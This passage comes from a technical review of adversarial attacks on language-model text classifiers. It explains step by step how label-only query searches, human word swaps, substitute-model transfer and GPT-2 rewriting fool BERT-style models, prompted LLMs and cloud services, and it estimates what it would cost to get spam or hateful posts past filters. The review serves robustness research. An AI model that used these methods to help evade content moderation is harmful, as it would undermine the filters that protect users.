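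The third step is where the method saves queries, because the attacker can generate and reject any number of candidates on their own computer. The acceptance rate is

α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) · g(x′ | x*)]).

Here π estimates how promising a text is, and g adjusts for the chance of moving from one text to the other. The estimate has two factors, π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′).

A reflects how often changes at the position just edited have gone with a flipped label. If f(j) is that count for position *j*, then

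A = e^f(j) / (e^f(1) + e^f(2) + … + e^f(n)).

Q measures the quality of the text as a weighted sum:

Q = 0.25 S + 0.50 C + 0.15 G + 0.10 P.

S is the similarity in meaning to the original text, and C is the reduction in the number of changed words since the starting text. G is 1 if the candidate has no more grammatical errors than the current text and 0 otherwise. P compares how predictable the wording is under GPT-2, a small language model. Computing these four terms doesn't require querying the target.

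In an example with invented numbers, the current text came from editing a position with three recorded flips, and it has a quality of 0.60 and a similarity to the original of 0.80. A candidate came from editing a position with only one flip, but has a quality of 0.66 and a similarity of 0.85. The ratio of the A terms is e^(1−3) ≈ 0.135, the ratio of the Q terms is 1.1, and the g terms contribute a factor of e^(0.80−0.85) ≈ 0.95. Their product, α, is about 0.14, so with β set to 1 the attacker would submit this candidate about one time in seven. If the candidate had come from editing a position with four flips, α would be 1 and the attacker would always submit it.

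Two of the printed formulas seem to do the opposite of what was intended. The g terms slightly favour the less similar text, although Guo and colleagues say these terms are meant to guide the search towards texts that keep the meaning. P rises as the wording becomes less natural, yet it has a positive weight. Both effects are small, and the team's code may differ from the paper.

The exponential in A is a bigger concern. A position that flips the label three times early on gets e³, or about 20, times the weight of one with no flips. The search may then keep returning to the same few positions, much like the greedy methods it is meant to improve on. It also can't use a word that the random start left unchanged, even if changing that word alone would have flipped the label. Metropolis–Hastings is guaranteed to converge to the right distribution in the long run, but 50 or 100 queries are too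 few to rely on that guarantee.

Guo and colleagues tested the two factors, Q and A, separately on film-review sentences. The attack changed an average of 16.6% of the words with Q alone and 19.6% with A alone. The full method changed 14.0%, so combining the factors changed fewer words than using either alone. Even with the full method, only 29% of the submitted candidates flipped the label.

### Starting from the original with labels alone

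The other approach, inside-out, starts from the unaltered text and tries, without scores, to rank its words by how much they affect the label. *LimeAttack*, by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, does this by hiding several words at a time. Hiding one word seldom changes the label, but hiding five or six may, and from many such tests the attacker can work out which words tend to be missing when the label changes.

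LimeAttack makes as many of these damaged copies as the text has words, each with a different random set of words hidden, and submits them all. It then fits a linear model to the labels,

g = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_n x_n,

where x_i is 1 if word *i* is present and 0 if it is hidden. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weight θ_i serves as the importance of word *i*. For a 20-word sentence this costs 20 queries, the same as TextFooler's ranking, but the result is much rougher, since the model has 21 unknowns and only 20 yes-or-no answers to go on.

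LimeAttack then replaces words in order of importance. Without scores, it can't measure which partly edited texts are closest to flipping the label, so it keeps ten at each step, some of the most similar to the original, some of the least similar, and some chosen at random. Keeping only the most similar ones flipped fewer labels, probably because a replacement that barely changes the meaning often has little effect on the classifier's score.

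With a budget of 1,000 queries, LimeAttack changed BERT's label on 39.3% of film-review sentences, compared with 30.1% when it picked the words at random. The rough ranking therefore helps, but picking at random achieves about three-quarters as many successes.

### PivotAttack's search for the words that hold the label

A linear model gives each word its own weight, so it can miss words that matter only together. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) look for a pivot set, a small group of words that preserves the label even when the rest of the text changes. In their example, "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" preserved the label more often than keeping any other single word, but not often enough until "character" was kept too.

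For a set of words *S*, let p_S be the probability that the label stays the same when the attacker randomly hides words outside *S*. Liang and colleagues want the smallest set for which p_S is at least 0.85. They can only estimate p_S by submitting copies of the text with words hidden, and each copy uses one query, so they have to choose which sets to test.

This is a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing which of several slot machines with unknown odds to play. Here each candidate set is a machine, and playing it means hiding some of the words outside the set, submitting the text and checking whether the label stays the same.

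1. Submit five copies of the text with random words hidden. If the label survives so reliably that it is unlikely to flip, give up on this text and save the remaining queries.
2. Start with an empty set and form one candidate set for each word in the text.
3. Estimate p_S for every candidate, with an upper and a lower limit.
4. Divide the candidates into those whose estimates are above 0.85 and those below. From the first group take the one with the smallest lower limit, and from the second the one with the largest upper limit. Play both again, because these are the two whose places are most in doubt.
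5. Stop when the limits separate the two groups well enough, and keep the best set.
6. If its p_S is still too low, add each remaining word to it in turn and repeat from step 3.
7. Replace the words in the finished pivot set with near-synonyms, preferring the version closest in meaning to the original. If queries remain, move on to other words in the order that the estimates suggest.

The limits come from a method called KL-LUCB. If *p* is the observed share of surviving labels after *N* plays, the lower and upper limits are the smallest and largest values *q* for which

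p · ln(p / q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)) < β / N.

The left side measures how badly a true probability of *q* would fit an observed share of *p*. Playing a set more often increases *N*, which brings the limits closer together. The allowance β grows slowly with the number of sets and rounds, because more comparisons bring more chances of being misled by luck. β also depends on δ, the error the attacker will tolerate.

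The published settings make the method's statistical guarantee very weak. In the first step, β is −ln δ. If the label stays the same in all five random hidings, the lower limit on the true probability is δ^(1/5). With the conventional error of 0.05, that limit would be 0.55. Liang and colleagues set δ to 0.85, which raises the limit to 0.97 on the same five observations. They also let the chosen set fall short of the best one by up to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. These settings guarantee only that the chosen set is within 0.9 of the best with a probability of at least 15%, which almost any choice would satisfy.

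The query budget is also tight, since the search for pivots can use at most 80 of the 100 queries. Taking five samples for each word of an 18-word sentence would use 90 in the first round. When the quota runs out, the program uses the best set found so far, so at this budget the bandit is a rule of thumb for allocating queries.

Choosing the pivots still helps somewhat. On film-review sentences against an older kind of network, PivotAttack flipped 50.6% within 100 queries, compared with 46.0% when its pivot set was random. LeapAttack, which starts from an altered text and works back toward the original, flipped 45.2%. Most of PivotAttack's lead over LeapAttack therefore seems to come from choosing the pivots, and very little from starting at the original text.

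The reasoning behind pivots also has a gap, because more than one set of words in a text can be enough to preserve the label. In a review that calls a film dull, lifeless and badly acted, any one of those descriptions may be enough, so replacing one of them may not change the label. The program abandons some of these texts in the first step because their labels survive random hiding so reliably.

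### Why LeapAttack scores both 94% and 38%

Guo and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues all attacked BERT on the same collection of film-review sentences, using labels alone and at most 100 queries, but they reported very different results. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, with the average share of words changed in brackets.

| Attack | Guo and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
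|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 93.6% (27.2%) | 36.6% (5.3%) | 26.6% (5.6%) |
| TextHoaxer | 93.6% (16.9%) | 37.0% (4.9%) | 27.0% (5.5%) |
| LeapAttack | 93.6% (17.0%) | 37.6% (5.0%) | 26.5% (5.4%) |
| LimeAttack | | 40.1% (5.8%) | 29.2% (5.9%) |
| PivotAttack | | 47.5% (5.9%) | |
| LBA | 93.6% (12.4%) | | |

The likely cause is a cap on edits. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10% of the words. Liang and colleagues start from a limit of 10% but let PivotAttack exceed it, up to an unstated maximum, while queries remain. They also excluded sentences of ten words or fewer from one of their other datasets as too short to attack within the limit. Guo and colleagues mention no cap, and in their table even LBA's average is above 10%.

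Such a cap is very strict on short texts. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, the attacker may change one word in a sentence of 11 to 20 words and none in a shorter one. Liang and colleagues' sentences average 18 words, so PivotAttack's 5.9% is about one word. Guo and colleagues' sentences average 20 words, so LBA's 12.4% is about two and a half words and LeapAttack's 17.0% is more than three. The low figures therefore mostly measure how often an attacker can flip a label by changing one word, while the high figures mostly measure how often an attacker can flip it with no limit on the number of changes.

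All the label-only methods in Guo and colleagues' table have the same success rate, 93.6%, which fits this explanation. Every method started with the same random procedure. Once that procedure has flipped the label, the rest of the search can only improve the text, so the success rate doesn't depend on which method follows. The 93.6% rate doesn't show that LBA is better at flipping labels than PivotAttack, or even than HLBB.

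The models and samples may also differ, but a difference in model accuracy is unlikely to explain the gap. Liang and colleagues' BERT labelled 85.0% of the sentences correctly before any attack. Guo and colleagues don't report their BERT's accuracy, but their success rates for this dataset all fit a total of 482 attacked sentences out of the 500 drawn, so it probably labelled about 96% of the sample correctly. Liang and colleagues also tested a DistilBERT model that was 97.6% accurate on this task, and LeapAttack flipped 24.3% of its labels, a smaller share than it flipped for their less accurate BERT.

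Differences of this kind probably explain why LimeAttack scores 40.1% in one capped study and 29.2% in the other. Scores from different papers can therefore differ by about ten points without any real difference between methods. PivotAttack's lead over LimeAttack within a single study is smaller than that.

### What extra queries buy

Guo and colleagues' results on review sentences show the trade between edits and queries most clearly.

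| Queries allowed | Labels flipped | Words changed by HLBB | By LeapAttack | By HQA-Attack | By LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.7% | 31.0% | 23.6% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 93.6% | 27.2% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
| 150 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 12.1% |

Tripling the query budget raises the success rate by only four points, but it cuts LeapAttack's edits by more than a third. Most of LBA's reduction in edits comes early, and its last 100 queries remove less than half an edited word per sentence.

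When the budget rose from 50 to 150 queries, TextFooler's success rate rose from 14% to 73%, and the share of words it changed rose from 11.4% to 14.9%. TextFooler starts from the original text and has no successful edit until the label flips, so a larger budget lets it succeed on texts that need more edits. The label-only methods look much stronger at 50 queries because they flip the label first and then reduce the changes, while TextFooler spends its first 21 queries ranking words. An attacker with scores could also flip the label first, so the comparison doesn't show that scores are useless.

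When the number of edits is capped, an attack that needs fewer edits succeeds more often. If LeapAttack reduces the changes to a sentence from three words to one, Guo and colleagues record a smaller edit, while Zhu and colleagues, who cap edits, record a success instead of a failure. LimeAttack's success rate under the cap rose from 29.2% with a budget of 100 queries to 39.3% with 1,000. With the larger budget it used only 153 queries on average, so most of its searches evidently ended well before reaching the limit.

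Results differ for long texts, because a 10% cap on changed words allows 13 changes in a 133-word review. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, August 2026) tested label-only attacks with that cap, up to 1,000 queries and a minimum similarity in meaning of 0.9. Two of the three researchers also worked on PivotAttack, which had a budget of 100 queries, so the two papers' figures for DistilBERT can be compared.

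| Attack on DistilBERT | Review sentences, 100 queries | Review sentences, 1,000 queries | Business reviews, 100 queries | Business reviews, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextHoaxer | 20.0% | 36.6% | 7.0% | 63.8% |
| LeapAttack | 25.9% | 18.7% | 7.6% | 52.0% |
| LimeAttack | 27.8% | 31.6% | 8.0% | 19.0% |

More queries can't make LeapAttack worse at short sentences, so its drop there must come from differences in the rules or the samples. But the rise on business reviews is too large for such differences to explain. The main obstacle is the cap on edits for short texts and the limit on queries for long ones.

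OASIS runs three existing attacks one after another on the same text, with a shared budget. If one fails or changes too much of the text, the next starts again from the original. Chen and colleagues chose the sequence (HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker) by trying many combinations on 100 film-review sentences that BERT had labelled correctly. On DistilBERT, the sequence flipped 44.8% of review sentences and 75.1% of business reviews, barely more than the 43.8% and 73.9% that HQA-Attack flipped alone. The gain was larger on a ten-class set of questions, from 55.6% with HQA-Attack alone to 61.2%. Different attacks succeed on partly different texts, so one attack's failure is weak evidence that a text is hard to flip.

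Chen and colleagues also found that weakened versions of OASIS often made smaller edits on average, which they attribute to those versions succeeding only on fragile texts. The low edit rates under a cap are therefore due partly to this selection of fragile texts and partly to better searching.

None of these studies compared LBA and PivotAttack on the same texts under the same rules. For an attacker who may change only one word, the evidence on review sentences favors PivotAttack. On business reviews, LBA may well be stronger. Within 200 queries, it flipped BERT's label on 97% of them, changing an average of 8.2% of the words. Given that average, at least 18% of its successful attacks must have changed less than 10% of the words, and probably many more did. PivotAttack flipped 9.7% of business reviews within 100 queries, changing about one word. Because the budgets differ, these results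 don't settle which attack is stronger.

### Whether readers still agree with the label

To check whether the altered reviews kept their class, Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to classify 50 of them for each method and length. They chose the original label for 70.4% of LBA's short reviews and 90.6% of its long ones. The other label-only methods scored between 62.8% and 67.5% on the short reviews. With only 50 reviews per method, LBA's three-point lead over LeapAttack could be chance.

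The gap between short and long reviews is much larger. After LBA has changed about eight words in a 215-word review, the rest still contains plenty of evidence for the original label, while a 20-word sentence may have lost its only opinion word.

The volunteers didn't classify the unaltered reviews, so some of the 30% may be ordinary disagreement. Zhu and colleagues did include originals when they tested LimeAttack. Their readers agreed with the label for 81.2% of the original sentences and 76.7% of the altered ones, so changing about one word lowered agreement by only 4.5 points. Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the texts LBA produced with the smallest budgets. Its agreement with the label fell from 91.5% to 66.2% on the short reviews, which suggests that much of the loss is real, but only from 93.3% to 91.9% on the long ones.

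Multiplying success rates by these human judgements gives rough valid success rates against BERT. LBA would reach about 66% on short reviews with 100 queries and 80% on long ones with 700, while LimeAttack would reach about 22% on short reviews with 100. Allowing more edits makes each success less likely to be valid, but still produces about three times as many real evasions. PivotAttack has no equivalent figure because Liang and colleagues' readers judged which words it had picked out, not whether the altered reviews kept their class.

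Many of these texts would look odd to anyone reading closely. GPT-4o rated only 38% of LBA's short reviews and 68% of its long ones as fully understandable. One review praises "the best espionage picture to come out in weeks", and LBA flipped the review's label by changing "best" to "preferable". TextHoaxer's version of the same review ends with "the bigger espionage depiction to became out in weeks". A reader can probably still tell that LBA's version is praise, but would struggle with TextHoaxer's.

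## What people achieve by hand

TextFooler uses about 200 queries on a full film review to find out which words matter, whereas a person can read the review and guess. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested how well people do this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. Participants flipped the labels of about half the reviews and needed about 11 queries when they succeeded, but their successful edits often changed the review's meaning.

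### 43 people and 170 film reviews

The participants were 43 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They tried to fool a RoBERTa model that had been fine-tuned on full-length IMDB reviews and labelled 93.8% of the test reviews correctly. They could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each submission, they saw the model's new prediction and confidence. They had to submit at least 15 versions of each review before moving on to the next.

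Each person practised on three easier tasks first. When they wrote a misleading review from scratch, 80% of their attempts fooled the model. When they swapped words in an existing review and could ignore its meaning, 86% of attempts succeeded. When they had to preserve the meaning, the rate fell to 48.8%.

Mozes and colleagues then ran four programs on the same 170 reviews: TextFooler, a genetic algorithm, BAE (which takes its replacement words from a BERT model) and SememePSO (which looks for words built from the same basic units of meaning). Other people rated the sentiment of every altered review. The third and fifth columns of figures below are calculated from the published ones.

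| Attacker | Labels flipped | Flipped reviews that kept their sentiment | Valid success | Mean queries when successful | Queries per valid success, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 | 50 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 292.8 | 1,060 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558.1 | 19,300 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515.2 | 570 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956.3 | 172,000 |

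People had the lowest valid success rate of the five, although their gaps to BAE and the genetic algorithm could be due to chance. All these rates may be somewhat high, because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose average rating fell exactly between positive and negative. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that in this experiment people's edits stayed valid more often than the programs', but the published figures for sentiment show the opposite.

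Human edits added grammatical errors to 35% of the reviews, compared with 57% for TextFooler, 92% for BAE and 22% for SememePSO. Among the flipped reviews that kept their sentiment, readers found the human versions about as natural as the programs'.

One review describes a film as one of the "dullest" the writer has ever seen. TextFooler flipped the review's label by changing that word to "neatest", and SememePSO did it with "deepest". The human attacker changed "dullest" to "simplest" but also replaced six other words, including "nap" with "break" and "boggles" with "amazes". The genetic algorithm changed even more words and still failed. Readers rated all these versions clearly negative. A person with a dozen tries tends to change several words and hope that their combined effect is enough, whereas a program that can make hundreds of queries may find a single replacement that flips the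 label.

### What 10.9 queries leaves out

The average of 10.9 covers only the reviews that flipped and kept their sentiment. People submitted an average of 17.5 versions of the reviews they failed to flip. If their invalid successes took as many queries as their valid ones, they used

(0.488 × 10.9 + 0.512 × 17.5) / 0.283 ≈ 50

queries per valid success. On the published averages, TextFooler needed 47 times as many queries as people did. Counting failures and invalid flips reduces that to about 11 times.

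The figure also leaves out the queries the interface used to colour the words, which Mozes and colleagues did not count. The interface coloured each word by how much the model's confidence changed when an unknown token replaced it, which takes one query per word. For a 215-word review, the average length in Guo and colleagues' tests, colouring the words once would raise the human total to about 810 queries per valid success, more than TextFooler's 570. Whether it is fair to add these queries depends on whether people used the colours.

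People probably didn't use the word highlighting much. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin's follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), tested whether people replaced the highlighted words first. The correlation between a word's importance and its place in the order of replacement was only −0.05, where −1 would mean that people always started with the most important words. Attempts that replaced more important words succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.26), but people may have picked those words by reading the review, without relying on the highlighting. The lower figure of 50 queries is therefore closer to what people needed, as long as they could see the confidence score.

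Another point in people's favour is that the programs had no 11-query limit. With that limit, TextFooler would fail on nearly every full review because it couldn't finish ranking the words. Label-only methods that start from a randomly altered text would be a better comparison because they can work with few queries, but the comparison included none of them.

### Half an hour per review

Participants spent an average of 111 minutes on the four reviews in the final task, or about 28 minutes per review. At a valid success rate of 28%, that is more than an hour and a half of work per valid success.

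This average probably overstates the effort needed. The standard deviation was 120 minutes, larger than the average, so a few people must have taken very long, and some of them may have left the page open while doing something else. The rule about 15 versions also kept people working on reviews they had already flipped. Mozes and colleagues had expected the job to take less than an hour.

The job paid $12.40. If each of the 43 workers was paid once, the total was $533 for about 48 valid successes, or roughly $11 per success. Someone who badly wants a particular post to stay up might accept that price. A spammer would pay it only for wording that works in many messages. Otherwise, the spammer would prefer a program, because its queries cost almost nothing until the operator limits them.

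Mozes and colleagues repeated the word-swapping task with academic researchers in language technology, who flipped even fewer labels than the crowd workers. They give no figure, and they don't report how many of the researchers' flips preserved the text's sentiment. The researchers may have followed the rule about preserving meaning more strictly, in which case their valid success rate could have matched or exceeded the crowd workers'.

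### Help and handicaps

An ordinary user with a blocked post sees neither the colours nor the confidence score. Not having the score matters more, because someone who sees only the label may undo a change that was helping. Participants in the experiment also got their answers immediately, could practise, and did not risk losing an account. The 48.8% and the 10.9 queries are therefore too favourable as estimates for an ordinary user who replaces single words.

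But the experiment's rules made the task harder for participants. They couldn't cut a sentence, add a qualification or misspell a word, and they had to keep the text natural, which may not matter to someone posting for friends. Mozes and colleagues suspect that allowing only single-word replacements is unrealistic, even for people, and suggest studying changes to whole phrases. The reviews were also long, so replacing one word seldom removed most of the evidence for the label.

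These biases probably make the query count too low for almost anyone without a confidence score. They could make the success rate too high or too low, depending on how freely the person is allowed to edit.

People would probably have gained little by searching longer. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin found that people's changes moved the model's confidence most in the first few rounds and much less after about the sixth. Successes took 10.9 queries on average, with a standard deviation of 13.8, so a few long searches must have raised the average, and a typical success probably took fewer.

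### Which words people replace

The follow-up used only altered reviews that had kept their sentiment, and compared the words people chose with those chosen by the four programs.

People chose more common replacement words than TextFooler did. Their typical replacement was a little over half as common in the model's training texts as the original word, while TextFooler's was about one-twelfth as common. Programs produced swaps such as "like" to "iove" and "movie" to "conga". A defence that looks for unexpectedly rare words should therefore have more trouble detecting human edits than TextFooler's.

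People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of every program except the genetic algorithm. The average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) was 0.47 for people, 0.44 for the genetic algorithm, 0.57 for TextFooler and at least 0.66 for the other two. This comparison covers only 990 of the 1,303 human swaps, because the standard word list the team used lacked some of the words.

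Only 23% of the words people replaced were on a list of sentiment words, such as "great" and "awful", compared with 17% to 22% for the programs. The new words differed more. About 21% of people's replacements carried sentiment, compared with 14% of TextFooler's and 4% of BAE's, so people more often exchanged one opinion word for another, while BAE usually removed the opinion.

Some of those swaps replaced a word with its opposite, such as "love" with "hate" and "worst" with "best" among people's most extreme ones, and the programs made similar swaps. Readers still put the reviews with these swaps in the original class, because a long review can keep its overall opinion when one word is reversed. In other reviews, such swaps may have changed the overall opinion, which would help explain why 42% of people's flips were invalid.

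People preferred to edit the beginning and end of a review, perhaps because readers pay most attention to those parts. But edits in the middle changed the model's confidence about as much.

These results all come from one set of 170 reviews. The team did not record the participants' language skills or experience, so the averages may hide a few people who were very good at the task.

### Rewriting whole passages

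Pfründer and colleagues let people change more than single words. In May 2026 they asked 330 people to rewrite an account of a personal event so that a classifier would mistake a true account for an invented one, or the reverse. Participants could rephrase anything as long as they kept the meaning and stayed within 20 words of the original length. They had at most ten attempts and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each.

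The classifier was a fine-tuned ModernBERT with 78% accuracy. Its initial confidence was at least 80% on every account, so nobody could succeed just by slightly changing a text that was already near the decision boundary.

People made 52.2% of true accounts pass as invented and 52.7% of invented ones pass as true. The language model Llama 3.3, given the same task, succeeded with 4.2% of true accounts and 90.6% of invented ones. People reached their best version after 4.5 attempts on average, and the median participant finished the whole task in 26 minutes.

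The human rates cover only the 223 people left after the team removed 37 who failed attention checks and then 70 whose rewrites other readers judged to have drifted furthest from the original events. Counting those 70 as failures gives about 117 valid successes among 293 people, or 40%. That is higher than the 28% for film reviews, and people needed fewer attempts.

| | Film reviews, 2021 | Personal accounts, 2026 |
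|---|---|---|
| Permitted edits | Replace single words | Rephrase anything |
| Attempts per text | At least 15 | At most 10 |
| Time per text | 28 minutes (mean) | 26 minutes (median) |
| Valid success | 28% | 40% |
| Approximate time per valid success | 98 minutes | 65 minutes |

The freedom to rephrase probably helped, but the ModernBERT classifier was also much less accurate than the RoBERTa one, and a weaker classifier should be easier to fool. The checks differ too. Readers can tell whether a film review is favourable, but people detect lies barely better than chance, so asking them which accounts were true would have been little use. Pfründer and colleagues instead asked whether the rewritten account still followed realistically from a summary of the original events.

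### Writing against a model that keeps learning

A larger body of evidence comes from projects that pay people to fool a classifier, add the results to its training data, and then have people attack the new version. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a web platform for this. A contributor enters a text, sees the model's probabilities, and can ask which words influenced the prediction. Other people then check whether the model was wrong.

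In these projects, people usually write a new text or freely rework a sample sentence. They can abandon an idea that doesn't work because they don't have to get one particular post past the classifier. Their success rates therefore measure how easily people find *some* text that the model gets wrong.

In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues had 20 trained annotators target a RoBERTa hate-speech model over four rounds of about 10,000 entries each. The model's training data grew after every round.

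| Round | Entries that fooled the current model | Entries per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 27.8% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 27.7% | 3.6 |

The model became harder to fool, but more than a quarter of new entries still fooled it after three rounds of retraining. Retraining may not explain all of the drop in the fooling rate after the first round, because from the second round on, half the entries were small alterations that deliberately changed the correct class, and annotators wrote these without seeing the model's response. Meanwhile, the annotators were gaining experience, which would have raised the rate. The totals include both harmless texts that the model labelled hateful and hateful texts it missed, but only the misses help someone trying to get a post past a filter.

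In the rounds where annotators recorded the type of hate, the models misjudged 46% of entries expressing indirect hostility but only 18% of explicit threats. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) similarly found that people trying to fool a toxicity classifier used fewer words from a list of offensive terms than people writing without that aim. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) extended the method to German and collected 10,996 examples in four rounds.

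Sentiment classifiers were harder to fool. In *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers attack a RoBERTa model that sorted sentences into positive, negative and neutral. About 19% of their entries fooled it, and many workers used up all their attempts. Kiela and colleagues give 35% for what appears to be the same set of 19,975 sentences. They probably counted as errors the 17% or so of sentences that expressed mixed feelings, a class the model couldn't choose, which would account for almost the whole difference. The lower figure is the better guide, because a mixed review that a model calls positive is hardly an evasion.

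Success was rarer still when the model had to judge whether one statement follows from another. Crowd workers fooled the later models in fewer than one in ten attempts, according to Kiela and colleagues, who expected expert linguists to do much better. Each example in that project cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 in similar projects without a model to fool.

Averages per entry also hide that once a person has found a weakness, each further success takes very little effort. Some of Potts and colleagues' workers noticed that the model made mistakes when a sentence reported someone else's opinion and then denied it, and they wrote dozens of sentences with that pattern. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators reused sentence patterns so often that the team banned them.

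### No counts for large prompted classifiers

All the classifiers in these human experiments were small fine-tuned models. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study in which people try to evade a large prompted classifier by hand while researchers count their queries and have other readers check the results. The 2026 experiment used a large language model as a rival attacker, but its target was a relative of BERT.

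The existing figures are not enough to predict how often people would fool a large language model. Such a model may recognise a paraphrase that fools RoBERTa, which would lower people's success rate. It may also return only a label, without the confidence score that guided people in both experiments. A test could reuse the reviews, the instructions and the human results from 2021 and change only the target model.

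## Evasion with no queries or a handful

With ten queries, TextFooler can't finish ranking the words of a 20-word sentence. An attacker with so few queries can instead work out the edits on their own model and submit only the result. They can also have a language model rewrite the text, which an ordinary user can do by asking a chatbot for a paraphrase. A third approach, which works only on prompted classifiers, is to include wording addressed to the classifier. Researchers have tested all three approaches with about ten submissions or fewer, though most of the methods change far more than a letter or a word.

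### Why models share errors

An attacker can train a substitute for the target, then query the substitute without limit and compute its gradients. The attack depends on transfer, meaning that text found to fool the substitute, without using the target in the search, must also fool the target.

Transfer works when both models have learned the same thing. "Wonderful" appears mostly in favourable reviews, so nearly any model trained on reviews will treat it as evidence of praise, and replacing it with an unusual synonym weakens that evidence for all of them. In one example from *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a short review calls a film weird and wonderful. The attack used four other models to choose "extraordinaire" as a replacement for "wonderful", and BERT's label switched from positive to negative.

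Other errors are quirks of one model's training. To tell the two kinds apart, Liu and colleagues check how the substitute models classify a text's neighbours, which are versions with one more word replaced by a synonym. If the models misclassify the text but get most of its neighbours right, the error is probably a quirk. If they misclassify the neighbours too, another model is more likely to share the error.

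This idea comes from attacks on image classifiers, and it seems to add little for text. Leaving out the step that uses it lowered success against BERT from 58.8% to 58.4% on news stories and from 93.0% to 92.7% on business reviews. (The table for this comparison gives 99.1% for the full method on business reviews, but the main results give 93.0%.)

### Four substitutes and up to ten submissions

To attack BERT, Liu and colleagues used four substitutes: ALBERT, RoBERTa and two older kinds of network. They measure how strongly the substitutes together favour the true class *y* of a text X as

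δ(X) = Σ w_n · [p_n(y) − p_n(y′)],

where p_n is the *n*-th substitute's score, y′ is its highest-scoring wrong class, and w_n is its weight. The attacker wants δ to be as low as possible.

The weights matter because the attacker can't know which substitute most resembles the target. In an invented example with two classes, two substitutes give the true class probabilities of 0.70 and 0.45, so their margins are 0.40 and −0.10. With weights of 0.5 each, the weighted sum δ is 0.15, and the text still looks correctly classified. With weights of 0.2 and 0.9, δ is −0.01, and the same text looks like a successful evasion.

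1. Draw many random sets of weights and keep four that differ as much as possible from one another.
2. For one set of weights, rank the words as TextFooler does, then replace them with the synonyms that lower δ most, until about 20% of the words have changed.
3. Restore original words, starting with those that raise δ least, until the changes are within a limit of 15%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times for each set of weights, which gives up to 40 altered versions.
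5. Rank these versions by the average δ of their neighbours and submit the best ten to the target.

The attack uses queries only in its last step. It flipped BERT's label on 70.2% of film-review sentences, 58.8% of news stories, 93.0% of business reviews and 99.1% of full film reviews. In the same tests, the label-only method LeapAttack flipped 63.1%, 30.4%, 31.7% and 26.1%, using up to 100 queries.

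The advantage is largest on long texts, where a search that queries the target runs out of queries early. A search on the attacker's own models has no query limit, but it takes about 21 seconds for news stories and 245 seconds for business reviews, apparently per text, on data-centre graphics processors.

Like the 10% cap in the label-only tests, the 15% limit on edits favours long texts. Liu and colleagues report no human check of the results, and some of their examples weaken the opinion expressed, such as one in which "good" performances become "adequate". The success rates are therefore upper limits on valid success.

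### Substitutes trained on other data

Liu and colleagues mention no separate training data for the substitutes, so the substitutes probably learned from the same labelled texts as the BERT target. An outsider seldom has the operator's training data. The same four substitutes did worse against prompted models and commercial sentiment services, which were presumably trained differently.

| Target | News stories | Business reviews |
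|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.8% | 93.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |
| Google Cloud | | 75.3% |
| Alibaba Cloud | | 64.1% |

Success falls by 17 to 29 points. Training data is only one possible cause, because these targets also differ from BERT in size or design. The figures for the two cloud services come from only 100 reviews.

Na and colleagues ran TextFooler and BERT-Attack against a BERT model with no query limit, then submitted the altered texts to a different kind of network trained on another dataset. Across four datasets, TextFooler's texts fooled the second network 4.4% to 37.0% of the time, and BERT-Attack's did so 4.0% to 49.4% of the time.

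Their own method, Q-FAKER, makes one submission and uses no feedback from the target. The substitute is GPT-2 with an added layer of about 1,000 trainable numbers, trained on a different dataset for the same task. The program keeps the first half of a text and has GPT-2 write a new second half, one token at a time. At each step, it uses the substitute's gradient to shift GPT-2's prediction towards words that should make the classifier err. It then combines the shifted prediction p̃ with the ordinary prediction p, which is meant to keep the text fluent:

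p_combined ∝ p^(1−λ) · p̃^λ.

Na and colleagues set λ to 0.97, so a word's combined weight depends almost entirely on the shifted prediction. For example, a hypothetical word with an ordinary probability of 0.30 and a shifted probability of 0.05 would get a combined weight of 0.053.

The results against BERT varied widely.

| Dataset | Average length | Success with one submission |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, first dataset | 309 words | 5.1% |
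| Spam, second dataset | 312 words | 0.7% |
| Sensitive information, first dataset | 22 words | 54.6% |
| Sensitive information, second dataset | 29 words | 43.3% |

Length probably explains part of the gap, because half of a long spam message still contains plenty of evidence that it is spam.

The substitute's contribution is also unclear. In a test on toxic comments, giving the shifted prediction more weight raised success only slightly. Keeping less than half of the original text also raised success but sharply reduced similarity in meaning. Much of Q-FAKER's success may therefore come from replacing half the text, which requires no knowledge of the classifier.

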